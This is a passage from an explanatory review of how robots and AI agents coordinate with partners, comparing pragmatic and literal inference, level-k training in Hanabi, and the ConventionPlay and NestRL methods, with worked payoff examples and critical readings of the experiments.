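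Model 2 does better because two errors happen to cancel. The robot underestimates the share of ordinary parcels, assuming half when the record has two thirds, and model 2 overestimates how often ordinary parcels end up on the middle shelf. If the robot knew that only a third of parcels were urgent, model 1 would also reach 4/27 and model 2 would drop to 16/125. On average, no model does better than an exactly correct one used with the right starting beliefs.

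When every available model is wrong, though, the one that predicts better can lead to worse inferences, even if the robot's starting beliefs are right. Suppose a worker always uses her right hand and puts each parcel on the correct one of two shelves 90 percent of the time. One model includes her habit of using her right hand but treats her choice of shelf as random, so it gives each of her actions a probability of 0.5. Another is right about the shelves but treats her choice of hand as random, so the probabilities it gives her actions have a geometric mean of 0.36. The first model predicts her actions better, but a robot using it would learn nothing about where the parcels belong, while a robot using the second would identify the right shelf nine times in ten.

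Something similar may have happened on the colored grid, since the pedagogic model predicted the teaching participants better than the literal model did, but the literal robot's guesses were at least as good. Milli and Dragan offer this only as a possible explanation. One could instead fit the model to give the true goals the highest probability, but they point out that this is much harder to compute, because the probability of one goal depends on what the model predicts under all the others.

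### The case for pragmatic robots

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied to this criticism in 2026. They argue that, "regardless of modeling accuracy", pragmatic robots respond more to what the human does and so give her more control over the outcome. They add that this reduces the known tendency of literal robots to be overconfident.

The reply is a passage in their review of earlier work. It rests on their theorem about games that one round of reasoning can solve and on calculations for the block-building game with two goals. They didn't test people or work out what happens when a literal human meets the pragmatic robot. Their payoffs are enough to do so, however. Let b be the prior probability that she wants both blocks at the side, and suppose it is below 1/3. With nearly perfect rationality, the pair earns:

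| Her goal and her first move | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| wants both at the side, places one at the side | 0 | 2 |
| wants one at the side and one on top, places one on top | 2 | 2 |
| wants one at the side and one on top, places one at the side | 2 | 0 |

The pedagogic human never makes the move in the last row, while a literal human with the mixed goal makes it half the time. In the order of Milli and Dragan's ranking, the four pairs earn an average of 2, 2(1 − b), 2(1 − b) and 1 + b. With b = 0.2, they earn 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. Either robot loses 0.4 by assuming the wrong kind of human, so the pragmatic robot is better if more than half of people teach. With b = 0.05, it is better only if more than about nine in ten do, because few people then have the goal that a literal robot can't serve.

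The first row supports Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. Someone who wants both blocks at the side gets them from the pragmatic robot even if she isn't trying to teach. The pragmatic robot puts its block at the side after either of her moves, so her own block decides the structure. The literal robot changes its move in response to hers, but always in the way that produces the mixed structure, so she can't get the one she wants.

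The last row counts against the claim that control doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A literal human who wants the mixed structure doesn't know that the robot interprets a side block as "both at the side", so half the time she steers it to a structure she doesn't want. The pragmatic robot is also the overconfident one here, because it becomes certain that she wants both blocks at the side when, with b = 0.2, a side block from a literal human should raise that belief only to 1/3.

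The two papers disagree mainly about which humans will use these robots, and less about how the robots behave. The ranking implies that a human who switches from literal to pedagogic behavior gains at least as much with the pragmatic robot as with the literal one. At the depot, she gains 3 with the pragmatic robot and 1 with the literal one. This sensitivity gives her useful control if she knows how the robot will interpret her behavior, but it is a risk if she doesn't.

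### Later evidence and other remedies

People can benefit from interpreting others pragmatically. In their later paper, Ho and colleagues showed participants demonstrations by people who had been either simply doing a task or showing how to do it. They told some participants that the demonstrator meant to communicate and others that the demonstrator did not. Participants learned better when the demonstrator had been showing how to do the task, and also when they believed the demonstrator meant to communicate. These results make it harder to blame the pragmatic robot's poor result on pragmatic interpretation in general. The robot's model of how people teach may have been less accurate than the human observers' understanding.

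A later test with artificial agents points to the same conclusion, but its learners were pragmatic in a different sense. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani had one simulated robot arm teach another to arrange three blocks into 35 configurations. During training, the pedagogical teacher and the pragmatic learner each earned an extra reward when it could infer its own goal from its own movements. Pairing the two led to faster learning than in ordinary pairs, especially from few demonstrations. But the learner never assumed that its teacher was pedagogical, and the teacher told it whether each guess about the goal was right. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when a robot wrongly assumes that a literal human is pedagogic.

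A robot might also learn whether its human is literal or pedagogic. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, criticize assigning the human a single strategy and want robots to infer how each user teaches. At the depot, this would be easy, because the robot can see whether the human plays a or b and reply with x or y. With a hidden goal, it can take much longer. Suppose the robot already knows that grass is allowed and watches only to learn whether the human is teaching. A literal human walks on the grass half the time and a pedagogic human does so three-quarters of the time, so it takes a little over twenty walks on average before the evidence favors the right answer by 20 to 1. If the robot doesn't know the rule either, a walk on the pavement could mean that grass is forbidden or that the human isn't teaching.

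Milli and Dragan suggest improving the human's teaching instead, by building robots that are easier to teach. The middle inequality of their ranking means that a literal robot does at least as well when the human teaches better. The recordings support this for a standard learning program that Ho and colleagues tested. The program assumed that every demonstration was an attempt to earn points, yet it recovered the values of the tiles more accurately from people who were teaching than from people who were only playing.

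## What do experiments with people and trained agents show?

The improving-response condition and the Boltzmann formula are assumptions about how people behave. Experiments can show how people adjust to a partner and how often they fail to. They can also show whether an agent that learned by responding to other agents, level by level, can work with a partner it has never met, as a robot must with each new user.

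### Students voting against a deadline

In *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline*, Bannikova, Dery and colleagues (2021) had groups of students try to agree on one of several options. Each student had a private ranking and started by voting for her favorite. In each later round, anyone who wanted to switch could apply, one randomly chosen applicant cast a new vote, and everybody saw the new totals. A group that hadn't agreed unanimously after ten rounds got a default outcome that all its members ranked last.

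The players in this game don't have a common payoff. Suppose two people each get 3 if they agree on their own favorite, 2 if they agree on the other's, and 0 if they don't agree. Both want to agree, but each has a reason to hold out and let the other give in, so a voting group can fail without anybody making a mistake. Failures of that kind aren't evidence about the depot, because the human there never has a reason to hold out. Whatever is better for her is equally better for the robot.

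Bannikova and colleagues also wrote bots that change their vote only when they must to keep an option they like in the running. Groups of only bots always agreed, while groups of only students sometimes didn't. Mixed groups agreed more often and earned more than groups of only students, and groups of only bots earned the most. In games where somebody voted against her own interests, groups agreed less often and took longer when they did.

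Irrational votes may do less harm than this comparison suggests, because it sorts the games by what happened in them. A group that disagrees for many rounds has more chances to cast an irrational vote, so slow games would contain more of these votes even if the votes did no damage. Bannikova and colleagues also didn't count it as irrational if a student refused to switch when only a switch would have saved the group, so the comparison leaves out this kind of failure, which resembles that of the human who never leaves a at the depot.

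Students who reached agreement did so sooner than the bots, which compromised only when they had to. Bannikova and colleagues suggest that the students may have feared ending up with the default. The researchers designed the bots to look only one step ahead because earlier experiments found that most people reason through very few levels, even in simple games.

### Are people willing to adapt to a robot?

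In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed 77 reports on people and machines that adapt to each other. Their search ended in January 2024, and more than half of the reports were from the last four years. The experiments they list are mostly small and vary widely. In one series, between 10 and 37 people worked with an artificial waiter in a virtual restaurant. In a 2021 study, van Zoelen and colleagues watched 18 people do search and navigation tasks with a robot and described recurring patterns, such as waiting for the partner to act or taking the initiative.

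Two of the larger studies are by Nikolaidis and colleagues, with 69 participants in 2016 and 170 in 2017. The first used a table-carrying task. Both used a *bounded-memory adaptation model*, in which a person's willingness to adapt varies and the robot has to account for it. By contrast, the guarantees for a robot that commits first assumed that the human would eventually best respond.

The depot example shows how much this willingness matters. Suppose the pair is at (b, y), earning 6 per round, with ten rounds left. Suppose also that some people switch to c after one round with a robot that sorts by destination, and the rest never switch. The robot tries z for two rounds and goes back to y if the human hasn't switched by the second. Over the ten rounds, the pair earns 90 if the human adapts and 48 if not, compared with 60 if the robot stays with y. Trying z raises the pair's expected earnings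 if more than two people in seven adapt. With a hundred rounds left, three in a hundred are enough.

So in a long task the robot can reasonably try its way even if most people are stubborn, as long as it gives up soon enough. In a short task it needs a good estimate of how many people adapt. An estimate from one task may not hold in another, since people probably switch more readily when the robot's way is obviously better, as it is here, than when the gain is small or slow to appear.

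### A card game that reveals private codes

A robot can prepare to work with people by practicing with artificial partners, but it may learn habits from them that nobody else shares. Researchers often study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The players build five stacks, one per color, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they place, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of a limited number of tokens to tell the partner which of the partner's cards have a certain color or number. The game ends if the players play three cards wrongly.

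Two agents that train together can give these hints private meanings. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that named one color to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Hu and colleagues detected such codes with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Agents trained only by playing with themselves scored 24.0 with their usual partner but 2.5 in cross-play.

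Training agents in levels of reasoning seemed like a way to avoid private codes. If level 0 plays at random, its moves carry no code, so level 1 has to rely on the literal content of the hints, and later levels can build on that. Hu and colleagues tried level-k reasoning, where each level trains with the level just below it, and a cognitive hierarchy, where each level trains with all lower levels. Both did badly, but two years later Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) got the idea to work in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*.

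| Training method | Score with itself | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **2020** | | |
| Cognitive hierarchy, level 5 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| Level-k, level 5 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Level-k, level 9 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| Level-k, level 10 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| **2022** | | |
| Level-k, one level after another, level 5 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels at once, level 5 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| Level-k, all levels at once, level 5 | 22.3 | 22.1 |
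| Best response to the whole level-k hierarchy | 23.4 | 23.3 |

In the 2020 runs, the level-k cross-play scores went up and down instead of improving steadily. From level 5 to level 10, they were 6.1, 2.1, 6.3, 1.8, 6.9 and 2.1. The payoff chain doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an agent paired with one a level below. These tests paired agents at the same level, like the two level-1 players at the depot who earn 0 together.

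Hu and colleagues point out that level-k reasoning is bound to fail in a much simpler game. Two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they get 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. With a random partner, each of the first nine earns 0.1 on average and the tenth earns 0.09. A level-1 player therefore picks one of the nine arbitrarily, and a level-2 player copies that choice. Separate training runs make this choice independently, so agents from two runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever.

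Their method, *other-play*, finds the tenth lever by randomly relabeling the partner's options during training. This mixes up the nine equal levers, so the agents can reliably coordinate only on the tenth. In Hanabi, shuffling the colors raised the cross-play score from 2.5 to 15.3, and also training the agents to predict which cards were playable raised it to 22.1. Unlike level-k reasoning, other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries.

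### Why did levels work the second time?

Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time. Each level kept learning to respond to a regularly updated copy of the level below. In the usual procedure, each level finishes training before the next one starts, so the learner faces a partner that never changes and can learn its arbitrary habits.

In a repeat of the usual procedure, run for comparison, the level-5 agent scored 22.8 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but only 17.0 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in 0.4 percent of games with its training partner and in about 20 percent with the others. When the levels trained together, the scores were 23.5 with training partners and 23.2 with partners from other runs, and the agents lost all their lives in less than 1 percent of games with either kind of partner.

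The payoff chain held even in the runs that generalized badly. When agents were paired with the level below, their scores rose from 0.03 at level 1 to 6.7, 18.0, 21.4 and 22.8 at levels 2 through 5. Each agent had learned to respond well to its own partner, but the chain doesn't guarantee that it will play well with a person who joins later and has different habits.

A changing partner reduces this problem because its early versions play almost at random and its habits don't last. Suppose a robot at the depot practices with a human who plays b in one version and c in the next. Over its whole training, the robot meets something like a human who mixes the two, so it can't count on either. In Hanabi, this mixing makes the partner's moves less informative about hidden cards, so the learner has to rely more on the literal content of the hints. Cui and colleagues tested this by training a program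 to draw inferences from a level-1 agent's moves. The program's error was 1.58 when the moves came from the agent's final version and 1.70 when they came from versions at many stages of training.

Training the levels together explains only part of the improvement since 2020. At level 5, it raised the cross-play score from 17.2 to 22.1. But training one level after another scored only 6.1 in 2020, so the remaining 11 points must have come from other differences between the experiments, such as the learning program or the amount of training.

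The last method in the table adds an agent that trains with every level of the hierarchy, but mostly with the top two. It did better than the level-5 agent in cross-play and with a bot that almost always hints numbers (17.0 compared with 15.9). With a bot that prefers to hint colors, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Scores fell when every level in the hierarchy was trained to respond to all the levels below it. Most of the partners are then beginners with unreliable hints, so the agents learn to hint less.

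### Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a bot that had learned only by playing with itself. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games with the first and 85 percent with the second. Two people played each deck, one with each bot, and the person with the other-play bot scored higher on 15 decks, lower on 3 and the same on 2.

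Instead of testing with people, Cui and colleagues paired their agents with a program trained to imitate human play in about 209,000 online games. The agent that responds to the whole hierarchy scored 16.6, the level-5 agent whose levels trained together scored 15.9, and the one whose levels trained one after another scored 13.0. An other-play agent scored 8.6, although a similar bot had averaged 15.75 with real people.

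These last two numbers aren't comparable, because the bots and the scoring rules differed. In the experiment with people, a team that lost all its lives kept its points, while Cui and colleagues gave such a team zero. If the 45 percent of games that were lost had counted as zero, the average with people would have been at most 13.75, even with perfect scores in the rest. We also can't learn from an imitation of past games whether a person would get used to a particular bot after a few games, which is the kind of adjustment the recursion describes.

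### Partners who can follow

In Hanabi, the partner's policy is fixed by the time of the test, but a person may adapt to a robot while the robot adapts to her. Loftin and Oliehoek proved in 2022 that no learning program can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games, and they proposed ordering the players into levels to avoid this limit. Two methods from 2026 use such levels, and both start from level-0 agents with fixed habits instead of random ones.

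In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) call each such set of compatible habits a *convention* and build three levels:

- Level 0 consists of agents that learned by playing with themselves. Each follows one convention and never changes.
- Level 1 consists of followers. Each trains with a different selection of level-0 agents, so some followers know only conventions of low value.
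- Level 2 is the final agent, which trains with everybody at levels 0 and 1.

At the depot, one level-0 human would always take the large parcels and another would always sort by destination. One follower could do either, depending on the robot, and another could only sort by size. A good level-2 robot would try sorting by destination first and go back to taking the small parcels if the human didn't follow. This is the commitment strategy from earlier, except that the robot learns by practice when to stop.

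Sriraman and colleagues measure success by *coordination efficiency*, the payoff as a percentage of the most that any policy could earn with the same partner. A depot robot that earns a payoff of 6 scores 60 percent with a human who could have followed it to a payoff of 10, but 100 percent with a human who can only sort by size.

They tested the method on two simple tasks, choosing matching actions over repeated rounds and moving to the same landmark. In one version of each task all conventions were worth the same, and in the other some were worth more. They compared three other agents. One trained only with level 0, another trained with level-0 agents that made varying numbers of random moves, and the third was a two-level version of the whole-hierarchy agent from Hanabi. With followers that none of these agents had met before, the efficiencies were:

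| Task | ConventionPlay | Level 0 only | Level 0 with random moves | Whole hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, equal values | 89.8 | 85.8 | 72.8 | 87.2 |
| Matching, unequal values | 75.2 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Landmarks, equal values | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| Landmarks, unequal values | 88.8 | 78.5 | 74.2 | 81.1 |

The clear gains are in the two tasks where conventions have unequal values. When all conventions are worth the same, an agent gains nothing by looking beyond the first one that works. The other agents also accepted the first one that worked when the values were unequal, and often settled for a worse convention than the follower could manage.

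Skill at leading lowers efficiency when both partners have it. In the matching task with unequal values, two copies of the ConventionPlay agent reached an efficiency of 60, while two copies of the whole-hierarchy agent reached 92. Each ConventionPlay copy may have been waiting for the other to give in. These figures are averages over three training runs, and no people took part.

### Learning to go first

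*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar hierarchy in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks on opposite sides of a counter have 40 time steps to make one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, and the cooks can't talk. They play five times in a row with the same partner, so they can learn from earlier attempts.

Level 0 consists of three hand-written programs, each of which always makes one particular salad. Level-1 agents train with all three and, because these partners never switch salads, learn to wait and see which one the partner is making. In 85.5 percent of the games in which either player plated an ingredient, the level-1 agent committed to a salad after its partner did. The level-2 agent trains with ten level-1 agents and learns to commit first, which it did in 79.6 percent of such games with ten new level-1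 partners.

The comparison agents, which used five existing methods for adapting to a partner, had trained only with the level-0 programs and succeeded about 95 percent of the time with fixed partners. With the new level-1 partners, their success rates ranged from 35 to 56 percent, compared with 82 percent for NestRL. The comparison agents had learned to follow, and when both cooks wait for the other to choose, they may never start.

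Biswas and colleagues then retrained the five methods with level-1 partners. The methods' success rates rose to between 68 and 92 percent, and three of them beat NestRL, by margins ranging from slight to clear. NestRL's own network had reached only 63 percent when trained with level-0 partners. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the choice of training partners, which can help other designs at least as much as NestRL.

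In a larger kitchen with six recipes, each partner could make only two of them, and the agent had to find out which. NestRL succeeded 77 percent of the time and the five other methods between 28 and 41 percent. This comparison is less informative because here the other methods had trained only with fixed partners. Biswas and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1, a language model from OpenAI, without any training on the task. It succeeded 89 percent of the time in the small kitchen, more often than NestRL, but only 33 percent in the large one. Its success rate in the large kitchen rose from 16 percent in the first game with a partner to 46 percent in the fifth, so it was slowly working out what the partner could do.

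NestRL's agent used its first ingredient as a test. The partner typically reached for a matching type of ingredient after 12 steps if it could use the agent's first one, and after 29 steps if it couldn't. But the agent seldom recovered from a wrong first choice. It switched to the right type in 61 percent of those cases and then succeeded in only 21 percent of them. It did well overall because its first choice was right 87 percent of the time.

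### Does freezing the lower level help or hurt?

Biswas and colleagues prove that private codes can't arise in their procedure, partly because the partners at each level stay frozen while the next level trains. But Cui and colleagues blamed frozen partners for private codes in Hanabi, even though their level 0 had no code either.

The theorem avoids this conflict because it also assumes at least two partners at each level and a single policy that forms an equilibrium with each of them. The Hanabi agents that trained one level after another each had only one partner. An agent can't rely on a partner's peculiar habits if it has several partners or if those habits keep changing. Variety among partners seems to matter more than whether they are frozen.

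The second assumption is demanding, because the learner must lose nothing while it finds out which partner it has. This is impossible at the depot if the human might be committed to b or to c. The robot has to move at the same time as she does, so any first-round choice will earn too little with one of these two possible partners. The kitchen results therefore support the method better than the theorem does. Agents that had trained together succeeded in every game with their own partners but in only 19 percent with strangers, while NestRL's success rate fell by 13.5 percentage points.

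### Twenty-five people in the kitchen

Biswas and colleagues also tested NestRL with 25 people recruited online. After practicing with simple programs, each person played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE, in varying order. PACE had been the best of the five other methods before the retraining. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6 percent of games with NestRL and 52.0 percent with PACE. People rated NestRL as more adaptive (4.4 out of 7, compared with 2.6 for PACE) and felt less rushed with it.

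The average difference of 27.6 points is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 51 points, calculated from the reported test statistic. People must therefore have differed greatly in how much NestRL helped them. The version of PACE in this comparison had trained only with level-0 programs. The retrained PACE did as well as NestRL with artificial partners (83 and 82 percent), so it might have done as well with people. The study supports training with partners who adapt, but it can't show that NestRL is the better design.

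Over the five games of a round, deliveries became more frequent with NestRL but stayed about level with PACE. Biswas and colleagues attribute the increase to the robot adapting to the person. The robot carries information from one game to the next, but so does the person, who may have learned that this partner goes first and that following it works. Erasing the robot's memory between games for half the participants could help separate the two explanations. If those participants' deliveries still increased, the people would be doing at least some of the adapting.
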